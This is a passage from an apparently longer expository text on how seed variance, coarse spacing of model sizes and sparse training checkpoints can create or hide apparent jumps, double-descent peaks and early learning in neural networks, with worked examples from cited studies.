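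Even a steady trend can come from a single lucky or unlucky seed. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a competition entry trained on four amounts of data. With the original seed, the error rate fell from 4.9% to 3.5% as the amount of data grew. With three new seeds for each amount, the average error was about 4.0% for all four.

In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue that chance differences between runs can also explain sudden jumps as model size increases. They revised the paper in February 2026 and renamed it *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*.

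### Two tasks and hundreds of seeds

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network that GPT-3 uses, from scratch on two tasks. In the counting task, the model sees two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and writes out every number from the first to the second. Training sequences had a maximum length of 30, and the main test used length 60. In the addition task, the model adds two long numbers and writes the digits of the answer in reverse order, with labels that show which digits belong together. Training problems had up to 35 digits, and test problems had 40.

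Both tests therefore measure whether a model has learned a procedure that also works on longer problems. An earlier paper, *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), reports almost perfect accuracy on 100-digit addition, but with large differences between ten random seeds.

Zhao and colleagues trained each model size with 250 random seeds for counting and 200 for addition. They separately varied depth (the number of layers) and width (how many numbers the network uses to represent each token). They increased width by adding attention heads, which fetch information from other tokens. For addition, one series had six layers and seven widths from 64 to 768, and the other had a width of 512 and eight depths from 1 to 12 layers. The two series share one size, so there were 14 sizes and about 2,800 models. The test contained 64,000 problems, enough to keep the standard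 error of a model's accuracy below about 0.2 percentage points, so the differences between seeds are real differences between models.

### How two groups of runs produce a jump

In the addition task, every run at the smallest sizes fails on the longer problems. At many larger sizes, the runs split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group. The share of runs in the high-accuracy group grows gradually with model size, and that group's average accuracy also improves.

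A researcher who trains one model per size draws one run from each of these mixtures. If the runs at two neighbouring sizes come from the same group, high or low, the curve changes little between them. If the smaller model fails and the larger one succeeds, the curve jumps, even if the success rates at the two sizes are almost the same.

Zhao and colleagues searched the counting results for the seed with the highest breakthroughness score (the measure of sudden improvement from the previous section) and the seed with the steadiest rise. The first showed a sharp jump and the second an almost straight line, although the models had the same data and training settings. These are extremes from a set of 250, so they show the range of outcomes but not how common each is. Using the same seed number at every size doesn't link the points on a curve, because the number produces unrelated starting weights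 in networks of different sizes.

The mode, the most common outcome at each model size, also jumps because it stays near the bottom until successful runs outnumber failed ones, then moves to the top. In the addition task, the mode rose sharply at a certain size, while the mean over all seeds rose more smoothly. The share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs also rose gradually, except between two and three layers.

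On the counting task, chance can make a larger model look worse. Over part of the range, the success rate fell as width increased, and then it recovered, so the mean followed a U-shaped curve. Successful runs, however, kept getting more accurate as width increased. An earlier workshop paper with the same title, by Zhao, Saphra and Kakade (2024), described a similar division, in which depth affects the chance of success and width affects how well successful models perform.

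The revised paper adds a grammar task that makes the reason for two groups easier to see. The model learns to turn statements into questions from examples that fit both of these rules: move the first auxiliary verb, or move the main one. The rules give different answers for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", and only the second produces a grammatical question. On such sentences, a model scores about 100% if it follows the second rule and about 0% if it follows the first.

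### Four sizes and sixteen possible curves

Consider a hypothetical model family with four sizes, where 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% of training runs succeed. A successful run scores 100% and a failed run scores 0%. Averaged over many seeds, accuracy rises by 20, 30 and 30 points from one size to the next, but the most common score jumps from 0% at the second size to 100% at the third.

With one run per size, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible curves. In the table, each curve is four digits, ordered from the smallest model to the largest, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The probability of a curve is the product of the probabilities of its outcomes at the four sizes. For example, the probability of 0011 is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 34.0%.

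| Shape | Possible curves | Total probability |
|---|---|---|
| One clean jump | 0011 (34.0%), 0001 (22.7%), 0111 (14.6%) | 71.3% |
| Flat | 0000 (2.5%), 1111 (1.6%) | 4.1% |
| At least one drop | 0101 (9.7%), 0010 (3.8%), 1011 (3.8%), 1001 (2.5%), 0110 (1.6%), 0100 (1.1%), 1101 (1.1%), 1010 (0.4%), 1000 (0.3%), 1110 (0.2%), 1100 (0.1%) | 24.6% |

The researcher has a 71% chance of seeing a clean jump from complete failure to complete success, although the success rate never changes by more than 30 percentage points between neighbouring sizes. The location of the jump also depends largely on chance. If two laboratories each trained this family once and both saw a clean jump, there is a 63% chance that their jumps would fall between different sizes.

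Training the missing sizes could turn the false jump in the previous section into a slope. When the jump is caused by chance, adding sizes with one run each is more likely to produce a zigzag. Adding three sizes with success rates of 20%, 45% and 75% between the original four lowers the chance of a clean jump from 71% to 35% and raises the chance of at least one drop from 25% to 64%. A drop is a useful warning that the curve may depend on the seed, but seeing the gradual change in the success rate takes more seeds.

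A few extra seeds help only a little. With three runs at the size where 60% succeed, the standard error of the mean is 28 points, and reducing it to 5 points requires about 96 runs. The choice of summary statistic also changes the curve. The median of three runs is a success 3%, 22%, 65% and 97% of the time at the four sizes, so it rises more steeply than the mean. The best of three is a success 27%, 66%, 94% and 99.9% of the time, so the ability seems to appear in smaller models.

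### What stays abrupt

Some of the change was sudden even with hundreds of seeds. In the addition task, successful runs first appeared when the models reached two attention heads per layer or three layers, and the results immediately split into a high and a low group. Zhao and colleagues found no stage in which the failing runs gradually improved before separating. They interpret the split as the point where a model has the minimum capacity to learn the task. Counting has a similar limit. Models with one layer were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on, but every seed failed at length 60, whatever the width.

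The split came at a smaller model size than the jump in the most common outcome, so a researcher with one run per size would often overestimate the minimum capacity.

Zhao and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance to measure how quickly the results changed. This distance reflects how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to match another. The distance to the largest model's results fell sharply when the two groups appeared, then changed more slowly. If every run scored exactly 0 or 1, the distance between two sizes with success rates p and q would be √|p − q|. A rise in the success rate from 0 to 10% would then reduce the distance to a model with a 90% success rate only from 0.95 to 0.89. A sharp early fall therefore suggests that a substantial share of runs succeeded as soon as any did.

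Even so, how sudden the change looks depends on the available model sizes. Doubling the width from one head to two roughly quadruples the number of weights in the layers, and the experiment has no size in between. Nobody can test a depth between two and three layers, because a network must have a whole number of layers. The number of seeds also limits what the experiment can show, because 200 failures in 200 runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%.

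Exact-match scoring could have created the two groups, so Zhao and colleagues recorded the lowest probability that a model gave to any correct token in each test sequence, and averaged these values. This score changes continuously as a model improves, but the runs still often formed two groups, particularly on the addition task. On the counting task, the failing runs were more spread out when scored by loss.

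### Larger models with some layers reset

Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Training these models from scratch dozens of times would have been too expensive, so they reset the last attention layer and the output layer of the finished models to random values and continued training all the weights. The random reset takes the place of a new seed. The training text combined news articles with practice questions for MMLU, the multiple-choice exam from the previous section.

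When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training data, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored close to 0%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so these models had failed to answer in the required format. At a 10% share, the runs split into a group that still failed at the format and a group that scored 25% or more. Above a 20% share, every run did better than guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all did better than guessing at a 10% share.

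The 2025 version describes 20 resets per setting. The revision's main text gives 80 for both model sizes, but an appendix still gives 20 for the larger model. The number affects how strongly the results support the claim that the larger model reliably succeeds, because 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%, and 80 out of 80 with a rate of up to about 4%.

Accuracy near zero also hides differences between failing models. Some of these runs looked alike by accuracy but formed separate groups by loss. The revision applies a dip test to this loss. The test measures how far a set of values is from the closest distribution with a single peak. According to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, the main observations also hold under continuous loss measures.

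The experiment is still a weak test of how abilities appear in larger models. The 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 39.5% on MMLU before the reset, which left most of its trained layers intact. The results therefore show how reliably a model relearns to use existing knowledge in a given format. In the 2025 version, the larger models also trained for five passes through the data and the smaller ones for two, so size was not the only difference. With only two model sizes, the experiment can't show whether the success rate rises gradually with size. For Qwen2.5, the evidence of a gradual change comes from varying the data.

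### Evidence from models trained from scratch

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Pythia models trained from scratch on ordinary text, with ten random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a sequence that had already appeared in the prompt. All ten runs learned to do this at 160 million and at 410 million parameters, but some runs at smaller sizes never did.

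The step at which a model learned the task varied between seeds, and larger models learned it earlier on average. This may explain why success rates rise gradually with model size. All runs stop after the same number of steps, and the success rate is the share that have learned the task by then, so it is higher for larger models. Some of the failures in Zhao and colleagues' small models may likewise be runs that needed more than the 30,000 steps allowed for addition.

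Baherwani and colleagues also found a possible cause of the split between success and failure. They inserted the attention patterns from the first checkpoint that could do a task into the checkpoint before it. This restored most of the missing performance, which suggests that the main obstacle was learning which tokens to attend to.

Baherwani and colleagues' result of ten successes out of ten is compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, and it comes from a single example of the task. When they tried several examples, they listed only seven of the 410-million-parameter models as solving all of them. They also note that their tasks are elementary and that all their models have fewer than a billion parameters.

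*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) tested whether practice on one task helps a model with longer problems in a related task. It reports that, with five seeds and identical data, only some runs succeeded, and accuracy on the longer problems fluctuated strongly during training, so a run could count as a success at one checkpoint and a failure at the next. More general skills can be steadier. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports that core language skills appear at a consistent stage of training across seeds and model sizes.

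Differences between seeds tend to be small on broad tests of larger models. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that chance can change accuracy by 2 to 4% in models with 1.3 billion parameters. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three ordinary training runs of a model with 3 billion parameters averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across a set of tasks. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports that the predictions of larger models with different seeds become more similar again late in training, while those of smaller models never do.

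Differences of this size are far too small to explain GPT-3's 72-point jump in three-digit addition. But they come from broad tests, and a specific ability near the limit of what a model can learn may vary much more. Also, if 10% of all runs fail, a sample of three runs has a 73% chance of including no failures. GPT-3's addition and subtraction scores both improved between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, but both scores at each size come from the same training run, so their agreement doesn't rule out a lucky or unlucky seed.

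## Double descent: a narrow error peak between the tested sizes

In double descent, a model's test error (its error on new data) falls as the model gets larger, rises to a peak, then falls again. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model is just large enough to fit all its training data. The rise and fall can fit between two tested sizes, and the plot then shows steady progress.

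*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) named the pattern double descent. Textbooks had already taught its first part, a U-shaped error curve on which models get worse beyond a certain size. Belkin and colleagues propose that a model at the threshold has to fit every error in the training data, which usually takes extreme weights. A much larger model can fit the same data with many different sets of weights, and common training methods tend to find a set of small ones, which gives a smoother function.

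### The peak in least squares

Linear regression is simple enough to calculate the peak exactly. Suppose there are n training examples, each described by p independent Gaussian features, and the correct answer is a weighted sum of the features plus noise with variance 1. Least squares chooses the weights with the lowest squared error on the training data. If several choices fit perfectly, the version used here takes the one with the smallest weights. The variance term, which is the part of the expected test error caused by noise in the training answers, is then

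p/(n − p − 1) for p ≤ n − 2,

n/(p − n − 1) for p ≥ n + 2,

and infinite for the three sizes in between.

The upper line comes from the effect of noise on the fitted weights. If X is the n × p table of features and ε is the noise, the noise shifts the weights by (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε. The expected squared length of this shift is the expected sum of the p diagonal entries of (XᵀX)⁻¹. Each entry is the reciprocal of a sum of n − p + 1 squared standard Gaussian numbers, so its mean is 1/(n − p − 1). Above the threshold, the same argument applies to the n diagonal entries of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. Near p = n the sum has only a few terms, so it is often close to zero and its reciprocal is very large.

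With n = 100, the formula gives these values:

| Features p | Variance term | In a doubling series (16, 32, 64, ...)? |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | yes |
| 64 | 1.8 | yes |
| 90 | 10 | no |
| 98 | 98 | no |
| 102 | 100 | no |
| 110 | 11.1 | no |
| 128 | 3.7 | yes |
| 256 | 0.6 | yes |

An experimenter who doubles the number of features each time sees a small bump at 128 and no peak near 100. If the rest of the error falls fast enough over the same range, even the bump disappears. Tenfold steps are worse, because the variance term never exceeds about 0.5 at 3, 30, 300 and 3,000 features.

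The term is 10 or more only between 90 and 111 features, a factor of 1.23. By the formula for missed transients, applied to a logarithmic size axis, a series of doubling sizes with a random starting point has a 30% chance of including a size in that range. More data doesn't make the peak easier to detect. With 10,000 examples, the term is still 1.8 at 6,400 features and 3.6 at 12,800, while at p = n − 2 it has grown to 9,998.

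These values are averages over many training sets. Near the threshold, occasional huge errors pull up the mean, so most single runs fall below it. A single run at p = 98 can therefore understate the peak even though the model size is right.

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, prove a fuller version of the formula. In this version, relevant features that the model leaves out act as extra noise, and above the threshold, the part of the signal that n examples can't determine also adds error. In one of their examples, the answer depends on 100 features, the model uses a random selection of them, and there are 40 training examples. Their formula gives a total error of 4.0 with 32 features, 25.7 with 38 and 1.3 with 64. With all 100 features, the error falls to 0.67, lower than at any size below the threshold. If the experimenter knows which features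 matter most and adds those first, the best model is a small one, to the left of the peak.

### How high and wide the peak is in networks

Belkin and colleagues first looked for the peak in random-feature models, which are two-layer networks with a fixed, random first layer, so training them is a least-squares problem. With 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST as training data, the test error peaked at 10,000 features, as expected from the theory. The model at the peak could not classify digits at all, while models with many more features did better than the best small model.

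They also trained ordinary networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 digits. They expected the threshold where the number of parameters roughly equals the number of training examples times the number of possible answers, which here is 4,000 × 10 = 40,000. A network with H hidden units has 795H + 10 parameters, so the threshold corresponds to about 50 units. A doubling series would include 32 and 64 units but miss the threshold between them.

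The choice of starting weights could have shaped this curve. Below the threshold, each network started from the weights of a smaller trained one, while above it every network started from random weights, so the training method changed right where the peak was expected. Belkin and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with random starting weights throughout, and the curve became noisier but still showed double descent.

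A related doubt applies to their random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. They enlarged a single tree until it fitted the data, then added more trees, and plotted both kinds of growth on one axis. *Evaluating Double Descent in Machine Learning* (2025) describes the criticism that the peak in such plots may only mark the switch from one kind of growth to the other. This criticism is weaker for networks in which only the width changes.

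Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) extended the search to modern networks in *Deep Double Descent*. They trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, at widths up to its usual 64 on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They gave 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20% of the training images a wrong label, depending on the run, and trained for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data). With correct labels, the test error levelled off around the threshold. Wrong labels turned this plateau into a peak, which became more prominent as their share increased. A peak appeared even with correct labels on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and in transformers trained to translate.

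These peaks have no single height or width. Classification error can't exceed 100%, so its peak can't grow without limit as the least-squares peak does. Nakkiran and colleagues write that the width of the critical range depends on the data and the training procedure in ways they don't fully understand. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the same work, describes the peak without label noise as "smaller and easy to miss".

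With noisy labels, the peak can be wide enough to show up in a coarse series. In *Reproducing deep double descent*, the blogger stpn repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with only seven widths, each twice the one before. With 10% wrong labels, the networks of width 8 and 16 did worse than the one of width 4, and width 32 did better again. Doubling the width of such a network roughly quadruples its parameters, so error was raised over at least a fourfold range of sizes. The ranking is read from a plot, and small differences could be due to chance, but a peak as narrow as the one in the table above would probably have been less visible at this spacing.

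At the speed of stpn's laptop, 64 widths at five noise levels would have taken nearly five months.

### The same peak during training

Nakkiran and colleagues found that the test error of one large network can also fall, rise and fall again as training continues. They explain both peaks with effective model complexity, the largest number of training examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. Training for longer or adding parameters raises this number, and the test error peaks when it is about equal to the number of examples in the training set.

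This gives three kinds of training curve. If a network is too small to ever fit the data, its test error keeps falling. In a medium-sized network that can barely fit the data by the end of training, the error falls and then rises, so stopping early is best. A large network passes through the critical range during training, so its error falls, rises and then falls again. In the experiments that Nakkiran and colleagues list, the peak over training time appeared only when some labels were wrong, whereas the peak over model size sometimes appeared without wrong labels.

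In stpn's runs with 10% wrong labels, the larger networks' error rose at around 100 to 300 epochs, then fell again and ended below its earlier minimum. Testing every 500 epochs would have missed both the first minimum and the rise, and could easily have produced a curve that fell from start to finish. Testing every 50 epochs would have given about five measurements during the rise.

Testing a model at closely spaced points in training takes much less compute than testing closely spaced model sizes, since a test after each epoch needs only one pass through the test set. The common practice of stopping training as soon as the test error rises is a bigger obstacle, because it ends the run before the second descent can begin.

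### Was the peak really overlooked?

Belkin and colleagues suggest that sparse sampling helped to keep double descent out of sight. The peak occupies a narrow range, they argue, and an experimenter whose sizes miss that range may conclude that larger networks are simply better. They list other obstacles too: statisticians often worked with a small, fixed set of features, people who used random features kept their number far below n to save computation, and regularisation and early stopping weaken the peak. (Regularisation is any method that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely.)

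The peak had already been in print for three decades. In *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020), Loog, Viering and colleagues trace it to a 1989 experiment by Vallet and colleagues, which used the same minimum-norm regression as above but varied the number of examples instead of the number of features. Opper and colleagues derived the effect theoretically in 1990. Raudys and Duin analysed it for a linear classifier in 1998, and in 2000 Duin published curves from real data that look much like those of Belkin and colleagues. According to *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023), researchers called it "peaking" in older papers.

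The early observations of the peak came from linear models, where solving one more size takes little time and a formula can give the whole curve. This fits the explanation that people miss the peak when they test too few sizes, but those who missed it, or saw only part of it, mostly did so for other reasons.

Breiman and Freedman derived the least-squares formula in 1983, but only for p ≤ n. This covered the left side of the peak, including the infinite values. Denser sampling in that range would not have revealed the second descent, which occurs where p > n.

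In 1992, Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat claimed that the variance of a neural network increases with its width. Neal (2019) points out in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* that the variance in their own digit experiment fell over roughly the last two thirds of the plotted range. Geman and colleagues attributed this fall to convergence problems and early stopping. Neal also says that seeing the error peak can require dense sampling of model sizes and specific experimental details.

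Sparse sampling more plausibly explains why some later experiments show no peak. *Regularization Matters* (2018) reports that test error falls with the number of hidden units, based on sizes that double each time. On artificial data the sizes ran from 16 to 1,024 units, and every run fit the training data only from 128 units upwards, so a narrow peak could have fallen between two of the smaller sizes. However, the curve averages only the runs that reached zero training error, and training included weak regularisation, which could also have hidden a peak. On MNIST the sizes began at 64 units. An earlier paper, *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014), had found that 32 units were enough for zero training error on MNIST, so the later experiment probably started above the size at which any peak would occur.

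Early stopping is a better-supported explanation for a missing peak than sparse sampling, because researchers have compared curves with and without it. Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018), in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, saw a sharp peak at the threshold that vanished when they stopped training early. Nakkiran and colleagues mostly found the same, except on CIFAR-100 with correct labels, where the peak over model size remained even when they stopped each network at its best point. Regularisation can have a similar effect, and Belkin, Hsu and Xu cite a proof that the optimal amount removes double descent from linear regression.

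Often the error curve has no peak between the tested sizes. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that test error most often fell steadily with model size, and that double descent appeared when the training labels contained errors. Popular benchmark datasets have mostly correct labels, so a researcher who used them in the usual way could have tried every width and found at most a plateau. Sparse sampling may have hidden a few peaks, but it can't be the main reason double descent got so little attention before 2018.

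Large language models are probably too small to reach the threshold. Belkin and colleagues note that their n·K rule puts it at around a billion parameters for ImageNet, which has about a million images and a thousand classes. Many networks trained on ImageNet have fewer. The OPT models were trained on 300 billion tokens, with at least 10,000 possible next tokens, so the rule puts their threshold at at least 3,000 trillion parameters, some 17,000 times the size of the largest OPT model. The rule is crude, but the margin is so large that the wide gaps between the sizes of OPT or GPT-3 models are unlikely to hide a double-descent peak.

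### Where to put the extra sizes

The double descent peak has a predictable location, unlike most events hidden between tested sizes, so a few well-placed sizes can replace a dense sweep. In the least-squares example, a doubling series from 16 to 1,024 features has seven sizes. An experimenter who didn't know where the peak was would need about 21 evenly spaced sizes to guarantee a point where the variance term is at least 10. One who knows that the peak is at p = n can see it clearly by adding 90 and 110 to the original seven.

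For neural networks, training error is a better guide to the threshold than parameter count. The n·K rule worked for the small networks of Belkin and colleagues, but *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* used 50,000 digits, for which the rule predicts a threshold at 500,000 parameters. Its 32-unit network already had zero training error with only about 25,000 parameters. One likely reason is that a network can rank the right digit first for every image with far fewer parameters than it needs to reproduce the target values exactly, and the rule predicts the threshold for exact reproduction.

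A practical search therefore starts with a coarse series of sizes and records the training error at each. It then adds sizes between the last model that clearly fails to fit its data and the first that fits it almost perfectly. Nakkiran and colleagues used an average training error of 10% as their cut-off, but they say they have no principled way to choose it, so it makes sense to extend the search somewhat on both sides. It is also worth training several seeds per size in this range. When Nakkiran and colleagues combined the predictions of five networks by majority vote, the improvement over single networks was greatest near the threshold, which suggests that individual runs differ most there.

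The peak moves when the training conditions change, so the search for it has to be repeated. More examples, more wrong labels and data augmentation (training on randomly shifted or mirrored copies of the images) move the peak towards larger models, while longer training moves it towards smaller ones. In one translation experiment, one size of transformer did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000, because the larger data set had moved the peak close to that size. Testing only this size would give the false impression that more data hurts in general.

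Experimenters can also vary the amount of data instead of the model size, as Vallet and colleagues did in 1989. Loog and colleagues stress that the number of examples matters relative to the complexity of the model. An experimenter can therefore cross the threshold in small steps by training the same network on, say, 3,000, 3,500, 4,000 and 4,500 examples. This is particularly useful for deep networks, where one step in width can increase the number of parameters by a large fraction.

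## BERT: learning that was over before the first saved checkpoint

Just as a double-descent peak can fall between two model sizes, much of the learning in BERT, a language model from Google, happened between the start of training and the first trained checkpoint in a public set. The training software hides about 15% of the tokens in a text, and BERT learns mainly by predicting them from the words on both sides.

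*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) released 25 BERT models that differ only in their seeds, each trained for 2 million steps. For five of them, the release also includes checkpoints from every 20,000 steps up to step 200,000 and every 100,000 steps after that. That makes 29 saved states per seed, counting the untrained network and the finished one.

The first 20,000 steps are only 1% of the run, or about an hour of the roughly 4.5 days a full run took. The 165 released models take up 68 GB, so another 29 early checkpoints for each of the five seeds would have added about 60 GB. But Sellam and colleagues mainly wanted to measure how much results differ between seeds, and checkpoints from the first hour hardly matter for that.

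### The first 20,000 steps

In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) studied when BERT learns different kinds of information. They used probes, small classifiers that try to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the network's internal activity. On many of their nine tasks, the network at step 20,000, the first saved checkpoint, already held nearly as much information as the finished one. They therefore retrained the five networks from their original starting weights and saved checkpoints at step 10, every 100 steps up to 1,000, and every 1,000 steps up to 20,000.

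Most of the learning missed by the official checkpoints took place between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The new schedule has ten checkpoints in that range and the official one has none.

| Task | How probe scores developed |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech, topic | Above 90% of the final score by about step 10,000 |
| Grammatical relations, coreference (which words refer to the same thing) | Largest gains by step 10,000, then a slow climb until about 100,000 |
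| Named entities | Similar, but still rising after 100,000 |
| Sentiment, inference between sentences | Early growth and another small rise after 100,000 |
| Question answering | Mostly near the level of guessing, with some improvement after 100,000 |

The official checkpoints are frequent enough to show the slow changes in the lower rows. For parts of speech, they show only a low score at step 0 and a high one at step 20,000. On a logarithmic axis, which cannot show zero, the official curve would begin at step 20,000, close to its final height. On a linear axis, the rise would look almost vertical even with the new checkpoints, because the steep phase takes up less than half a percent of the run.

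Probes scored more than 60% on parts of speech even with an untrained network, probably because each word has a fixed random vector from which a probe can memorise the word's usual part of speech. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues therefore also measured codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit the correct labels using the probe, including the bits needed to describe the probe itself. A shorter code means that the network represents the property more consistently. For parts of speech, the code kept getting shorter after the score had levelled off, so the network was still changing.

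The steep phase also coincides with the warm-up, the first 10,000 steps, when the weight updates gradually get larger. A different warm-up might well have made the learning happen earlier or later.

### How close the repeated run came

A repeated run can fill a gap only if it resembles the original. The exact training text of the MultiBERTs isn't public, so Müller-Eberstein and colleagues assembled a similar collection from Wikipedia and books. They continued training to step 40,000 to compare their networks with the official ones at steps 20,000 and 40,000. The probe scores matched well and followed the same trend between those steps.

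The repeated and official networks matched less closely internally. Each probe identifies a set of directions in a network's activity, and the angle between two sets measures how much they differ, from 0° for identical to 90° for unrelated. Repeated and official networks were about 60° apart. Networks with different seeds were more than 80° apart at the same step, so sharing starting weights did make the networks more similar. But consecutive checkpoints within a single run were closer still, about 45° apart during the steep phase and 5 to 20° apart near the end.

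The repeated run is therefore similar to the original but not identical. A reader can join the two curves of probe scores at step 20,000, but can't follow one internal direction from one run to the other. Repeating the run also took much more work than saving extra checkpoints the first time would have. Training for 40,000 steps took about 50 hours on one graphics processor, and preparing the text took 160 hours.

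### Attention to syntax came before grammar

Researchers sometimes want to know which of two changes came first. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT with three seeds and tracked both an internal structure and an ability that might depend on it.

The structure is a pattern of attention in which some of BERT's many attention heads come to specialise in a grammatical relation, such as the one between a verb and its object. For each relation, Chen and colleagues picked the head whose strongest attention most often linked the right words, then calculated the share of correct links over all relations. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence, and the model is right if it gives the acceptable one a higher probability.

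The loss dropped steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000. The attention score jumped at the start of the drop and then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and accuracy on BLiMP began to rise sharply only after the attention score had levelled off. The attention score jumped at about the same time in all three seeds.

To date these changes, Chen and colleagues look for the step t at which the curve f bends most sharply upwards, that is, where

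[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

is largest. If a checkpoint is missing at the required distance, they estimate its value from its neighbours. For a straight rise that lasts longer than Δ, this rule finds the beginning. For an instantaneous jump, every step in the stretch of length Δ before the jump gets the same value, so the date can be up to Δ too early. With Δ = 5,000 steps, the value in the paper's worked example, the possible error is half as long as the whole drop in the loss. It's larger for faster changes, so the rule could exaggerate the delay between a sudden rise in attention and a slower rise in grammar.

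Other evidence supports this order. Chen and colleagues trained more networks with a penalty on attention between grammatically related words. After 100,000 steps, these networks scored 67% on BLiMP, compared with 74% for ordinary BERT, and showed no clear onset of either change. When they lifted the penalty partway through training, the timing of the attention pattern shifted, but grammatical ability still rose after the pattern appeared. Across the 25 finished MultiBERTs, however, the attention score was unrelated to grammatical ability.

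### What the official checkpoints could have shown

Chen and colleagues applied the same measurements to the five MultiBERTs runs with intermediate checkpoints. The attention score had risen and levelled off by step 20,000, and the increase in BLiMP accuracy also appeared to happen by then. They conclude that the results are compatible with their account, but that the checkpoints are too far apart to show when the attention spike happened or to reveal a clear break in BLiMP accuracy.

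The official runs seem to have learned somewhat faster than the new ones, but even at the slower pace, they would probably have had no checkpoint between the two onsets. When checkpoints are 20,000 steps apart, there is only a 25% chance that one falls between onsets 5,000 steps apart.

One comparison is uncertain even with the new checkpoints. Chen and colleagues tested how well each network could guess a hidden word from excerpts of different lengths. With the attention pattern suppressed, the network improved first on long excerpts and then on progressively shorter ones. Ordinary BERT seemed to improve on all lengths at once, which looks like one large breakthrough instead of a series of small ones. But ordinary BERT improved later in training, where Chen and colleagues had saved fewer checkpoints, and they warn that the wider spacing may be why the improvements look simultaneous.

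Checkpoint spacing also affects one of their tests of whether the changes were abrupt. They replotted the curves against the distance the weights had travelled, in case some steps were larger than others. They could measure this distance only by adding up straight lines between checkpoints, which are never longer than the actual path. Wider spacing therefore shortens the horizontal axis and can make a change look steeper. The breaks also appeared on two axes that don't have this problem, the overall size of the weights and their distance from the starting point.

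### Saving more often at the start

Researchers who expect early learning can save early checkpoints, as Pythia's developers did. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained an OPT model on the 100 million words of BabyLM, a text collection closer in size to what a child might encounter. They saved checkpoints at steps 100, 350 and 1,250, and then at widening intervals up to step 30,800.

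They evaluated these checkpoints on BLiMP, using perplexity to determine which sentences the model preferred. In 24 of the 67 categories, the model on average preferred the unacceptable sentences both early and late in training. This may be because it first learns which words tend to appear next to each other. For example, "Patrick is about to talk to" is ungrammatical, but "is about" is far more common than "is irritating", which appears in the acceptable version. Testing only the finished model would have revealed most of these errors, but not that they were already present early in training.

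Manna and colleagues conclude that the model's grammatical preferences take shape around steps 5,000 to 7,000. The dense early checkpoints make such a date possible, but the analysis doesn't use their full resolution. One of its two methods for dating a change puts each of the 67 categories at one of only five steps: 3,450, 4,900, 6,850, 8,200 or 9,750. The average dates for the different groups of categories lie between steps 6,234 and 6,994, a range smaller than the gap between any two neighbouring steps on the list.

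The other method finds the point where the average before and the average after differ most. It often gives a different date from the first method. For sentences that test transitive verbs, it puts the change at step 350 instead of 6,850, and for causative verbs at 30,000 instead of 8,200. An average over only a few checkpoints is noisy, so the dates from this method tend to fall near the ends of the record. The method also gives every checkpoint equal weight, although some represent a much longer stretch of training. The paper's definition of "early" has the same problem, because it covers the first 30% of checkpoints, not of steps. If checkpoints are saved more often at the start, the analysis has to account for the uneven spacing.

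### Scanning first and saving later

Saving checkpoints densely at the start of training helps only if the change of interest happens early. The method in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* works whenever the change happens, because it scans each run first and then retrains it to save chosen steps. The paper studies how small networks that learn modular addition respond to a brief disturbance during training, which required checkpoints from comparable stages of 20 runs, each 30,000 steps long.

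Scanning every 100 steps gave about 6,000 candidates. The selection rule divides them into nine cells by weight size and training loss, then takes from each run the candidate closest to the centre of each cell. This left 145 checkpoints. The experiment used 114 of them, from the six cells that enough runs had reached.

The experimenters fixed the rule for picking checkpoints before these 20 runs began, and it doesn't use the response to the disturbance. If they had picked checkpoints after seeing the responses, they could have unintentionally favoured those that fitted their expectations.

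Retraining recovers the original network exactly, which the repeated BERT runs could not do. It requires the same data in the same order, software that gives identical results each time, and roughly twice the computation. The scan can miss an event shorter than 100 steps, or a change that affects none of the logged quantities. A researcher who later suspects that it missed something can repeat the run and save every step in the relevant range.

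The rule accepts only candidates from before test accuracy first reaches 95%, because a network that has already learned the task can later fall back below that level and have the same accuracy as one that hasn't learned it yet.

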